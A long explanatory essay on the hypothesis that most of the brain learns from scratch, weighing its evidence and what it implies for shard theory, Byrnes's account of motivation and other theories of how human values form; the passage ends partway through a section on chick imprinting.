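# Does the cortex learn from scratch? The hypothesis, its evidence, and what it implies about how values form

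## What does it mean for a part of the brain to learn from scratch?

According to the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which together make up most of the human brain, start out with no useful content and acquire nearly all of it by learning. The hypothalamus and the brainstem have working circuits from the start, and they supply the signals of good and bad that guide learning elsewhere. Steven Byrnes states the idea explicitly in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, last revised January 2026), part of a series on how people could safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that runs on brain-like algorithms. Byrnes is interested in motives. If a system's concepts sit somewhere in a huge unlabelled store, a programmer cannot easily write code that makes the system care about one of them, and genes have the same difficulty with a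 human brain. Shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, rests on the same premise.

The neocortex is the folded, six-layered sheet that forms the outer surface of the human brain and takes part in seeing, hearing, moving, speaking and planning. Byrnes uses "cortex" more broadly, to include the hippocampus (which forms new memories of events), part of the amygdala (which has a role in fear and other emotional responses) and a few smaller areas. The striatum, beneath the cortex, helps to select actions. Byrnes's "extended striatum" includes the caudate and putamen, the nucleus accumbens, the lateral septum and another part of the amygdala. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is best known for coordinating movement. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing and many reflexes. The hypothalamus, a very small region just above the brainstem,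 regulates hunger, thirst and hormones, and contains cell groups that drive behaviours such as fighting and parenting.

All these parts consist largely of neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. The stronger the synapse, the more a signal crossing it does to make the receiving neuron fire. A learning rule describes when synapses change strength. Under one classic rule, a synapse strengthens if the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Other rules also require a further signal, such as a burst of the chemical dopamine when things go better than expected.

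An artificial neural network is a program that imitates this arrangement in simplified form, with numbers called weights in place of synaptic strengths. Programmers usually set the weights at random before training, which is called random initialization. At that point, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat no better than chance. Training then compares each output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many examples until the labels are mostly right. The hypothesis is that large parts of the brain start out randomly initialized, or in an equivalent state.

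### Definition and anatomy

A part of the brain learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its outputs initially help the organism no more often than chance would, and it becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He suggests that neuroscientists compare this to memory. The ability to recall events is very valuable, but a hippocampus is useless until it has stored some. He puts the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum in this category, as very special kinds of memory module. The neocortex, for instance, can store a dense web of interconnected patterns and query itself in loops, but these abilities don't help the animal until it has learned some patterns.

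He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem, and the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. By his figures, the cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the volume of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%. Earlier versions of the post said that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. In July 2024 he lowered the figure to "more than 90%" by removing the pallidum and the thalamus. He removed the pallidum, a group of nuclei next to the striatum, because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He removed the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex, because it does other things besides serving as part of the cortex's learning machinery. He also allows for small exceptions, such as the olfactory bulb, which develops from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex but may work more like the thalamus.

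Measurements by weight are close to this. Herculano-Houzel (2009) reported in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the cortex makes up 82% of the mass of an adult human brain and the cerebellum 10%. The remaining 8% or so contains the brainstem, thalamus, hypothalamus and basal ganglia. The portion Byrnes exempts is smaller still, because the basal ganglia include the striatum, which he counts as learning from scratch. The imbalance is greater by neuron count, since of about 86 billion neurons, some 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex, which leaves roughly one billion for everything else. If Byrnes is right, about 99% of a person's neurons initially contribute nothing useful, and whatever a baby can do without learning it depends on the rest.

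### What the claim leaves room for

When Byrnes says that part of the brain learns from scratch, he allows that genes can supply its learning rules, the rules that turn stored content into output at any moment, its large-scale wiring, and its hyperparameters, meaning settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. His claim is therefore different from the blank slate, the empiricist picture of a mind that takes all its structure from experience, though readers often confuse the two. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, has a lot of built-in structure even when its weights are random. Each unit in its first layer receives input from only a small patch of the picture, and the same set of weights scans every patch, so a pattern learned in one place can be detected anywhere. This design builds in the facts that nearby pixels tend to belong together and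 that an object remains the same when it moves. Engineers call such a built-in tendency an inductive bias. Even with these biases, the network's output is useless until it has been trained.

Byrnes goes further and grants that 50,000 different parts of the cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still all learn from scratch. (He doubts that they do, because he thinks all areas of the cortex run much the same algorithm.) So evidence that genes shape the cortex, even in great detail, cannot refute the hypothesis unless it also shows that the shaping makes the cortex useful before it learns.

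The hypothesis leaves room for both nature and nurture. The Steering Subsystem can hold any amount of innate behaviour. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. Genes can also build the system that trains a learning algorithm. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird sings, the brainstem scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the next attempt until the song matches the standard. The skill is entirely learned, but the song is typical of the species, and a naturalist would reasonably call it innate. Byrnes describes the example as made up but inspired by real findings. Some dopamine neurons in songbirds fire in a pattern that looks like a reward for singing well, and they send their signals to the vocal motor system.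 He does not know how the bird's brain works out the score, or whether hearing adult birds contributes to the standard.

Plasticity, the capacity of the nervous system to change durably, is a much broader notion than learning from scratch. Byrnes's example comes from Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020), *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*. They gave 138 male mice a daily encounter with an intruder for five days. About three quarters became more aggressive, and the change lasted as long as the team kept testing, up to three months. In those mice, one input to a group of hypothalamic neurons had grown stronger. Artificially strengthening that input, using light to drive the cells, increased the effect of the training, and weakening it reduced the effect. The mice that did not become more aggressive had lower testosterone, and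 a supplement produced both the aggression and the change at the synapse.

Byrnes compares that connection to a counter that tallies fights won and feeds a fixed rule to attack more readily after repeated wins. Any computer program with a variable can change in this way, and he calls such cases "idiosyncratic mutable variables". They have few adjustable values, perhaps only one, whereas a learning-from-scratch system may have millions and would probably work better with more. He accepts that a grey area exists in principle but finds that real examples fall clearly on one side or the other.

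The hypothalamus looks more complicated than that. Remedios and colleagues (2017), in *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, found that male and female intruders activated overlapping sets of neurons in inexperienced male mice. Separate sets emerged as the animals gained social and sexual experience. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate them, while the separation never appeared in mice that could investigate others but not mount or attack them. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (2017) adds that hypothalamic cells also began to respond to a nose-poke once mice had learned that poking earned them a chance to fight. Changing which cells respond to each sex takes more than a single counter, and Caltech's *how aggression leads more aggression*, a plain-language account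 of the 2020 experiments, attributes the effects of aggression training to changes at several sites in the brain.

This doesn't make the hypothalamus a learner from scratch. As Stagkourakis and colleagues note, activity in these neurons can trigger an attack in a male with no social experience, so the circuit was useful before it changed. The number of adjustable values seems a poor way to tell the two categories apart, and it seems better to ask whether the circuit did anything useful beforehand.

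### Who agrees and who does not

Byrnes calls his own survey of opinion a caricature. He expanded it in the latest revision after learning more about the range of views, as he wrote in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026). The connectionists are nearest to him. They model the mind as networks of simple units whose connections change with experience, and the 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*, by Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, applied that approach to child development. Byrnes cites the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who explicitly endorses a cortex that learns from scratch. He also expects sympathy from Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who contrast an "old" brain with a "new" one, though he finds that division slightly dubious. The closest match he has found in print is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms separate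 "hard-wired" from "soft-wired" domains along nearly the same boundary.

Byrnes places the tradition of evolved modules on the other side. Its members, who include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems. Byrnes expects them to deny that the cortex starts out useless, and he points to chapter 5 of Pinker's *The Blank Slate*. He puts Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models thought as a kind of probabilistic program, in the same camp.

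Other researchers use the term "evolutionary pretraining". In machine learning, a pretrained network has already learned from one body of data before it starts on the next, so it is competent at the new task from the start. Applied to the brain, the phrase implies that evolution did the first round of training and that genes pass on the result, giving the newborn cortex useful abilities at once. People who hold this view agree with Byrnes that the cortex is a learning machine, but disagree with him about whether its initial connection strengths already carry useful information, which experiments can help answer.

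Byrnes thinks two 2019 papers, Tony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* and one by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors, treat the brain as a single unit when they weigh learning against innateness. Neither, he says, considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ radically in how much of what they do is innate. If he is right, much of the evidence from animals that are born competent doesn't settle whether the cortex learns from scratch, because a competent brainstem could account for it.

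Byrnes is unsure how mainstream the hypothesis is. He thinks most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference, the veteran suggested a book from 1996 and explained that everyone had tired of the nature-nurture debate in the 1990s and moved on. Byrnes concludes that his position is probably "not too far outside the mainstream", but that hardly anyone goes on to ask the question that follows from it, which is what signal taught the cortex each thing it does. Stagkourakis and colleagues lend this reading some outside support. They describe as "one common view" the idea that deep structures such as the hypothalamus handle innate behaviour while the cortex and hippocampus handle learned behaviour. That view is weaker than Byrnes's, however, because a neuroscientist can assign learned behaviour to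 the cortex and still believe that the cortex begins with a good deal of useful wiring.

### When does a brain start?

A computer scientist can point to the line of code that initializes a neural network. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Jan, arguing from developmental neuroscience, asked what the equivalent moment would be in a brain. Candidates include the closing of the neural tube in the embryo, the formation of the first synapses, the pruning of surplus synapses, birth, and the opening of the senses. Jan argued that initialization and refinement happen together, and that whether to call a given change one or the other is a matter of taste.

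Byrnes answered by asking about algorithms instead of biology. If someone wrote code that did the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reasons, might that code look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm? If so, it does not matter that the brain has no single starting moment. An explanation of how the cortex learns language would likewise describe searches and computations and leave out the order in which synapses form.

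Jan accepted that such a program could end up in much the same state as an adult brain. But Jan argued that inborn information can be stored in the learning rule, the architecture or the starting weights, and is easily moved from one to another. In the extreme case, the first step of the learning rule could be "set every weight to its adult value". The system would start with random weights and be fully competent a moment later without having learned anything. Jan therefore questioned the point of insisting that the weights alone are free of inborn content. Jan added that brains also add and remove connections as they learn, and that an argument from hypothetical code should come with a demonstration that such code could learn what people learn.

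The extreme case shows that the definition should also require the improvement to depend on the signals that the system processes, and not merely on time passing. Byrnes seems to intend this, since he characterises learning algorithms by the number of values that input data can change. We then have to decide which signals count. Long before birth, a fetus hears sounds and moves its limbs, and its developing retina produces waves of firing without any light. Byrnes suggests that these retinal waves could serve as "fake sensory data" for the cortex to learn from. When Jan objected that animals reared with their eyelids shut still have cortical neurons tuned to the orientation of edges, Byrnes asked whether this was also true without retinal waves.

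### Four strengths of the claim

Byrnes admits that his phrase "useless at birth" is an oversimplification, and his arguments support claims of different strength. Four versions of the claim need separate tests.

| Version | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No useful output at birth | The newborn's cortex, striatum and cerebellum contribute nothing to adaptive behaviour | An adaptive newborn behaviour that depends on one of them |
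| No useful output before any activity | These parts may be useful at birth, but only after learning from signals in the womb, including spontaneous firing | Useful function in a part whose activity researchers had blocked throughout its development |
| Local randomness only | Genes lay down the large-scale wiring, and chance decides which neuron connects to which of its near neighbours | Precise connections between neighbouring neurons that arise without activity |
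| No innate concepts | Genes do not determine which neurons will come to stand for a concept such as "descendant" | Neurons that stand for such a concept without any relevant learning |

If a newborn recognised faces with its cortex, the claim about birth would be false. The claim about activity could still be true if the ability came from practice on patterns that the brain had generated itself. Studies of newborns alone therefore cannot settle whether the cortex learns from scratch, because even on the day of birth an infant's brain has had months in which it could learn.

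Byrnes argues that where a layer of neurons mixes its inputs at random, as he believes happens in the cerebellum and parts of the cortex, whatever reads that layer has to learn what the mixtures mean. Jan replied that neighbouring cells in the sensory and motor areas tend to carry similar signals. A neuron that connects at random to neighbours with nearly the same signal loses little by it, so genes could still arrange for useful output through the large-scale map. Whether random local wiring forces learning therefore depends on how much the neighbours' signals differ.

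The claim about concepts could be true even if the others are false. If the cortex had working edge detectors from the start, that would contradict any strict reading of "starts out useless", but genes would still have no way to pick out the neurons that will later represent having descendants. Byrnes relies on this claim when he argues that motives cannot attach directly to ideas. It is also compatible with a proposal by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, as Byrnes summarises it, that the brain begins with a stock of meaningless activity patterns and experience marks some of them as important. Those patterns would be present early, but their meaning would not come from the genes. Another reason tests on newborns are a weak check is that genes switch some things on late, as they do at puberty, so a concept could be missing at birth and still develop without learning.

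## How would values form in a brain that learns from scratch?

If the cortex starts without useful content, a newborn's cortex holds no love of music or sense of fairness, and an adult who has them must have acquired them. Shard theory and Byrnes's account of motivation both explain this through reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes whatever led to a good result more likely to happen again. In both accounts, genes build the innate reward function, the rule that determines when reward arrives, and most of the rest is learned from experience. The accounts differ on how elaborate that rule is, and on whether it can act on a thought or only on events such as the taste of sugar.

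### Shard theory

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain that they consider fairly mainstream. The first, for which they cite Byrnes, is that the cortex is locally randomly initialized, meaning that most connections between neighbouring neurons start out random.

Their second assumption is that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning it constantly predicts what it will experience next and corrects itself when it is wrong. The predictions range from whether a cell in the visual cortex will detect an edge to whether a person is about to recognise a friend. In this way the brain builds its world model, a learned store of concepts and expectations.

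The third assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. When hard-coded circuits in the brainstem and midbrain issue reward, the thoughts and mental routines that led to it become more likely to occur in similar contexts. Of the three, the assumption about the cortex is the most open to dispute, since neuroscientists widely accept that brains learn from both prediction errors and reward.

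Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making, and they call a learned influence a shard. "Context" means the signals that reach a circuit from the rest of the brain, which may have little to do with the person's surroundings. The definition is broad enough to include a fondness for donuts. Turner also suggests that he may have a narrow value against taking COVID tests, because he once tested positive and realised he would have to isolate alone.

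Their main example is a baby who comes to like juice. Suppose that genes build a circuit that issues reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the body needs food. A hungry baby happens to grab a juice pouch and gets some into her mouth, and the circuit fires. The circuit can't tell which of the many things going on in her brain led to the juice, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, suggests that a primitive circuit could follow a sloppy rule and strengthen everything that was running in the last 30 seconds but not just before. This strengthens the reach towards the pouch, but also any stray kick of the leg. Over many pouches, reaching grows stronger because it keeps leading to juice, while kicking doesn't lead to juice and survives, at most, as a tic.

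At this stage the baby has little more than a reflex to reach when she sees a pouch. Reflexes can link up. If crying brings an adult with a pouch, reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Meanwhile, she has been building a world model through prediction, and she comes to understand that a pouch is still there when she looks away. If she then turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, reward strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. A belief can now trigger the behaviour, which previously required the sight of a pouch.

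Once she can imagine the results of her actions, the juice shard can affect her plans. When she is choosing between the kitchen and her toys, the thought of juice activates the shard and makes a trip to the kitchen more likely. In Pope and Turner's terms, the shard bids for plans that her world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that won't. It favours juice itself rather than reward in general because reward strengthened thoughts and actions related to juice.

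A person could come to value friendship in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The person's brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts keep influencing later decisions.

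Udell uses competition between shards to explain why most people avoid heroin, even though they know how strongly it would reward them. In this account, they foresee that taking it would build a powerful heroin shard and that their other values would then suffer. Their avoidance is a good argument against the idea that people simply seek reward, but it is weaker evidence for shards. As one commenter on the overview pointed out, anyone with settled goals has a reason to avoid a drug that would change those goals.

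### Byrnes's account

Byrnes also uses a learned world model and innate reward, but he adds a stage between them. He builds on his division of the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026). The Asterisk magazine essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts the same division.

In Byrnes's account, the cortex produces thoughts, which include perceptions, memories and plans. Learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors and places largely in the extended striatum, estimate what each thought implies for things that matter to the body, such as whether it will lead to food. The Steering Subsystem combines these estimates into a judgement of how good the thought is. If the judgement is favourable, the thought tends to persist and lead to action; otherwise another thought replaces it. Someone deciding between the couch and the gym has to weigh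 comfort against health and pride, and Byrnes argues that the brain needs a single overall signal to choose.

Salivation is an example of how a predictor learns. Genes can build a circuit that detects food in the mouth and signals that saliva should already be flowing. The predictor receives signals from the cortex and adjusts itself so that next time it responds to the ones that were active just before the food arrived. Byrnes calls this supervised learning because the innate circuit supplies the right answer afterward.

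On its own, such a predictor looks ahead by perhaps a fraction of a second. Byrnes argues that a loop between the predictor and the Steering Subsystem lets it predict further ahead. When there is no food to check against, the predictor's later output can serve as the correct answer for its earlier output, so the response moves back to earlier and earlier signs of food. Eventually, reading the description of a dish on a menu is enough to make a person's mouth water.

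This also explains why a thought about the future can feel good now. Imagining eating a slice of cake tomorrow activates many of the same concepts in the cortex as eating one today. The predictors respond to whatever concepts are active, and they have learned that these ones go with sugar. The Steering Subsystem therefore treats the thought, and the plan to visit the bakery, as good before there is any cake. The same mechanism can also mislead people. Byrnes endorses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which thinking about studying Swahili is rewarding but studying it is not, so a person keeps intending to study and never does.

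Byrnes sees no deep division in the brain between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. He thinks that his social drives and the situations he was in led him to regard acting with integrity as good. He now feels some pull towards it even when he is sure nobody would catch him acting otherwise, though he admits the pull is not always enough to make him do it.

### Crude or intricate reward?

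Pope and Turner describe the innate reward circuitry as "crude", a word Byrnes says he would not have chosen. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), whereas describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. He supports the comparison with two rough counts, about 25,000 genes against about 100 trillion synapses. He agrees with Pope and Turner that genes cannot list a person's desires one by one, but they disagree about what a few thousand lines can do. Those lines could include separate rules for hunger, pain, status and companionship, each depending on the state of the body and the stage of life.

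Rats deprived of salt develop an appetite for it and are drawn to cues that predict extremely salty water. Turner conceded that a version of shard theory with only reward and prediction "loses points" on this result, and also on the fact that first-time mothers immediately care for their young. Maternal care seems the smaller problem, since the hypothalamus contains cells that drive parenting and neither account denies that it produces innate behaviour.

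The rats' behavior is harder to explain if a cue becomes attractive only through past reward. Byrnes's scheme can accommodate it, because a predictor could learn that a cue means a salty taste, while the Steering Subsystem separately determines whether salt is currently good based on the state of the body.

Learning by reflection raises a similar difficulty. People sometimes recognise an old mistake years later, only by thinking about it, and behave differently afterwards. In Udell's version of shard theory, the reward circuits detect only simple sensory signs, so a better understanding of the past should not by itself strengthen or weaken a shard. He lists this among the theory's unsolved problems and suggests that self-supervised learning may be involved. If the Steering Subsystem responds to thoughts as well as tastes, as Byrnes proposes, a painful realisation can itself change later behaviour.

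The choice between crude and intricate reward matters most for social feelings. When a reader asked Turner how simple reward could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know, but speculated that people might pick it up from their culture or develop it from bad experiences of ending up alone. Byrnes thinks the innate reward function marks impressing one's friends as good, just as it does eating when hungry. He also points out that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else but don't acquire the same concern for others, which suggests to him that innate reward plays a large role.

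But Byrnes admits that nobody yet knows what the human reward function is or how it works. This weakens his advantage, because a rich reward function that no one has specified can be made to fit almost any desire. The hypothesis that reward is crude does make testable predictions, though some of them seem to have failed already.

Both accounts allow rewards to change with age. Byrnes holds that the reward function differs between people and changes as they develop, and that sex drive, for example, rises at puberty without being learned. Turner sees no conflict between shard theory and reward circuits that vary with age or sex. On either account, a teenager can acquire new desires because a new reward begins to act on a world model that is already detailed.

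### Values or desires?

Byrnes has complained repeatedly that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires". He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and could list 5,000 more things he likes. He says there is obviously not a separate gene for each. He thinks some genes probably affect his taste for chocolate and others his sense of beauty, and that he would probably like the river a little more if he had had his first kiss there.

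Put this way, the claim that people learn their values sounds much less radical, since hardly anyone believes that a fondness for a particular river is innate. In ordinary use, though, a person's values are the desires they endorse on reflection, such as a commitment to honesty. A theory that explains the liking for the river does not yet explain why people come to endorse some of their desires. Turner accepts that the broad definition has "a real cost", so he prefers to speak of a shard, rather than a value, against COVID tests.

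Byrnes suggests that people's desires about their own desires come disproportionately from the drive for social status, which would make them simpler and more consistent than their other desires. This is a conjecture, but it is at least about values in the ordinary sense.

### Values as concepts learned from culture

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, starts from the ordinary sense of "values". He draws on Byrnes and on shard theory but gives reward a smaller role. In his account, human values are mainly linguistic concepts, such as "justice" or "what I should do", that people absorb from their culture. The cortex learns these concepts by prediction, without reward, much as a language model learns from text. Because they are prominent in conversation and in parents' instructions, they become prominent in the world model too.

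A concept learned in this way does not yet motivate anyone to act. Millidge describes two ways it can become rewarding and begin to do so. Other people may praise those who live up to it, and it may gain positive feeling from words like "good" and "right", which are already closely associated with it. Feeling spreads between related concepts, which he thinks is how propaganda works and why people who hold one political opinion often adopt others that have no logical connection with it.

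The other way bypasses reward. He argues that when basic needs are met, innate reward becomes sparse and gives little guidance, so a person asks what someone in the situation should do and acts on their world model's answer.

Byrnes doubted that words matter as much as Millidge claimed, since people readily value one meaning of a word and not another, and some cannot put their values into words. He also denied that innate reward fades in a comfortable life, because the wish to impress others remains. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in the cortex generally, and he agreed that status continues to bring reward. They still disagree about how much behaviour social drives explain directly, and neither proposes an experiment to measure it. Millidge calls his account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

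### Where each account needs the premise

Most of the mechanisms in these accounts would still work in a cortex with some innate content. For example, reward could strengthen a baby's reach for juice even if the baby were born able to recognise objects. Turner has said local random initialization is not essential to shard theory's mechanism. Pope and Turner need that assumption for the further claim that genes cannot build in most values directly, so values must come from reinforcement. If the assumption were false, Turner says, he would wonder what other complicated solutions had evolved and would put less weight on the mechanism.

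Byrnes's account of how thoughts connect to the Steering Subsystem depends on the cortex learning from scratch. If genes cannot single out the neurons that represent cake, the brain needs learned predictors to connect them with the hypothalamus. An innate concept in the cortex would allow a direct connection, so some desires could arise without training. Each would be an exception to his claim that all human motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. Innate preferences in the striatum would also be exceptions, because the predictors would then be biased before any training.

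Millidge's argument does not require the whole cortex to learn from scratch. His account of justice would hold even if babies were born with working edge detectors or an ability to recognise faces, since children would still have to learn the concept of justice from other people. His argument would be in difficulty if the cortex came with moral concepts, or if innate social rewards were strong and specific enough to explain moral behaviour without much help from culture. The second possibility is compatible with a cortex that learns everything from scratch.

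## Can genes attach a feeling to a concept the brain has not learned yet?

Byrnes places learned predictors between the cortex and the hypothalamus because he thinks genes cannot wire a learned concept directly to a feeling. Turner argued this in 2022, mainly using the fear of death. To cause that fear directly, genes would have to build a circuit that fires exactly when a person is thinking about death and then produces fear. The circuit would need input from the neurons that carry the thought. But a child learns the concept of death as part of a world model, which is probably in the cortex. If the cortex starts out locally random, chance and experience decide which neurons end up carrying the concept. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person. Genes would then have no reliable way to specify which neurons the circuit should connect to, so Turner infers that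 they do not directly make anyone afraid of death.

He applies the same reasoning to thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner, one's family, or another person's higher status, and to biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because of the time or money already spent on it. If no innate circuit can detect that a person is facing a sunk cost, the bias must come from somewhere else.

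The argument does not apply to the senses. Signals leave the eye through retinal ganglion cells, whose position is predictable, so genes could build a circuit there that responds to cute faces and triggers reward. Turner does not object to innate detectors of that kind.

Turner drew the argument from a problem in AI. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees cannot write, before training, a program that detects how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows which parts of the trained network will encode "tree". Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true: evolution solved this problem in a way that AI developers could copy, evolution solved it in a way they cannot copy, or genes cannot directly access most of the interesting concepts in human thought. He favours the third explanation.

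Learning from scratch is enough for Turner's conclusion, but he notes that it isn't necessary. Byrnes makes a similar argument in milder terms. He guesses that most people store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to the nearest millimetre, but not in the same neurons. He does not think humans are innately afraid of death, but he allows that they could be if the mechanism were indirect and involved learning.

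### Could concepts settle in predictable places?

Turner considered the possibility that concepts end up in predictable places without anything putting them there. Edge detectors form first, shape detectors build on them, and the concept of a person might always arise at a similar position relative to both. Genes could then wire a detector to that position.

Turner answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas in their brains, so the detector would connect to the wrong place and they would lose whatever concern for others it normally produces. Since blind people do care about others, he concludes that the detector either doesn't exist or isn't an important cause of caring.

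This argument rules out less than he claims. One commenter objected that the physical layout of a brain might change without changing how the concept of a person relates to whatever checks for it. People might also come to care about others through several routes, such as sight, voice and touch, so losing one might have little noticeable effect. The argument does count against any explanation that relies on a single visual route.

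Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s debate about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate, and his critic Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised the figure to 30%.

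The pecking example seems weak support for the drop to 3%, because it concerns how a movement develops and has little bearing on whether genes can link a feeling to a concept. The reason for the later rise is more relevant. Researchers had developed gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks that steers what they learn from chosen data into chosen parts of the network. If something similar steered learning about people into one region of the cortex, genes could connect that whole region to reward, whatever each neuron in it did. Turner says it is unclear whether the genome does this, but he now considers it possible.

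### Would the argument also rule out hearts?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that if genes had to examine an adult brain before they could shape it, no other organ could evolve either. Genes build hearts, spines and retinas without inspecting a finished one. Variants that build a slightly better organ spread through the population, and nobody fully understands how thousands of genes cooperate to produce even a finger. Miller thinks the claim about death rests on a failure of imagination.

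Turner and Pope replied that they accept the results of evolution and are asking what mechanisms could produce them. The possible mechanisms are limited, much as chemistry limits how a cell could work. Another commenter added that Miller had answered a claim about development as though it were about evolution. Natural selection can favour people who avoid dying, but only by changing how their brains develop. Babies are born with a blink reflex they had no use for in the womb, but not with an abstract fear of death.

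The comparison with the heart breaks down. Hearts take much the same form in everyone, so the vessels that have to join them can develop alongside them. But experience determines which neuron represents a learned concept, and that neuron may differ from person to person.

Miller is right, however, that evolution can serve a goal without building a concept of it. Some jumping spiders have extra eyes that face backwards and detect predators, which reduces their risk of death whether or not they have a concept of death. Turner agrees that selection has shaped people to be afraid in dangerous situations. He adds that such behaviour would look much the same whether or not genes could act on abstract concepts, so it is poor evidence for either side.

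One reader proposed a test that does not depend on the mechanism. If a gene's only effect was to change how its carriers think about seeking power, then genes would have fine control over that concept. The reader acknowledged that it would be hard to show the gene had no other effects. Pope replied that the mechanism matters to him because AI developers might be able to copy it. Miller's other main objection, that values are heritable, needs separate treatment.

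### Stored examples and bodily signals

Another commenter argued that genes could locate a concept after it had formed. In a deliberately silly version, the genome encodes ten pictures of trees, and once the brain has developed, some mechanism connects reward to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. The examples would only have to identify the concept roughly, without defining its boundaries. Death, for example, might be identified as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to act.

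Turner replied that these further concepts are just as hard for genes to reach. He compared such schemes to AI safety ideas that sound plausible until someone tries them. Someone else on his side pointed out that adults often have to explain to children that death is not a long sleep. People also have reason to avoid death because it would stop them from getting almost everything else they want. The commenter conceded that the fear of death could come from other fears, and expected genes to specify only a few concepts in this way.

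The proposal is more convincing for trees than for death. A crude stored picture of a tree is a sensory pattern, and a circuit that responds to it would be an innate visual detector of the sort Turner already allows. The examples that identify death are made of concepts such as illness, which the child also has to learn.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that animals had control systems for finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before they had a cortex. He argues that evolution connected the newer parts of the brain to these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict bodily signals along with everything else, so its concepts are tied to the old goals from the start. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response, and the brain learns to avoid situations that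 would trigger it. With hunger, the genes fix "not hungry" as the state to maintain, and the cortex learns which objects bring it about.

Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked what evidence shows that genes can attach feelings to abstract concepts this way. He also couldn't see how bodily signals would help explain love for one's family. Kulveit's account works well for hunger, because the body detects a lack of food without help from the cortex. It is less complete for the armed stranger, because the body cannot tell that an object is a gun. The brain must first have learned to associate guns with something the older system does recognise, such as pain or a loud bang.

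Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, proposes an answer he calls proxy matching. Genes build a simple, roughly accurate detector that, during a critical period, fires mostly when the thing that matters is present. The brain can then find the learned circuit that fires at the same times, and that circuit gradually takes over. Cannell suggests that sexual attraction begins with crude detectors for human shapes, and that jealousy needs two steps. Attraction first fixes on a particular person. Innate responses to signs of interest, such as gaze, smiles and touch, then help the brain identify the thought that this person is attracted to somebody else.

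Rough detectors should sometimes make mistakes, and Cannell cites some apparent examples. People get angry at inanimate objects and find drawings arousing. Relatives who grew up apart sometimes lack the usual aversion to sex with each other, which he attributes to a rule that treats the people most familiar in childhood as kin. These errors fit his theory, but they also fit shard theory, in which simple sensory cues trigger reward and the brain learns the rest.

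Turner challenged another defender of proxies to name a proxy for being cheated that would explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats. Turner said he always got stuck when he tried to think of one. Cannell's replies are most persuasive for attraction and attachment, where a face or a voice can serve as a cue.

### How a chick learns its mother

A newly hatched chick learns what a conspicuous object looks like from exposure alone, then follows it and avoids others. Biologists call this filial imprinting. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, 15 minutes of exposure can be enough. In nature the object is usually the mother, but in a laboratory it can be a plastic cylinder.

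Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues separated this learning from an inborn preference. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews the evidence. The learning depends on the IMM, a small area in the part of a bird's forebrain that roughly corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Damage to the IMM abolished chicks' learned preference for artificial objects such as a coloured box, but only weakened the preference of chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl, the chicken's presumed wild ancestor.

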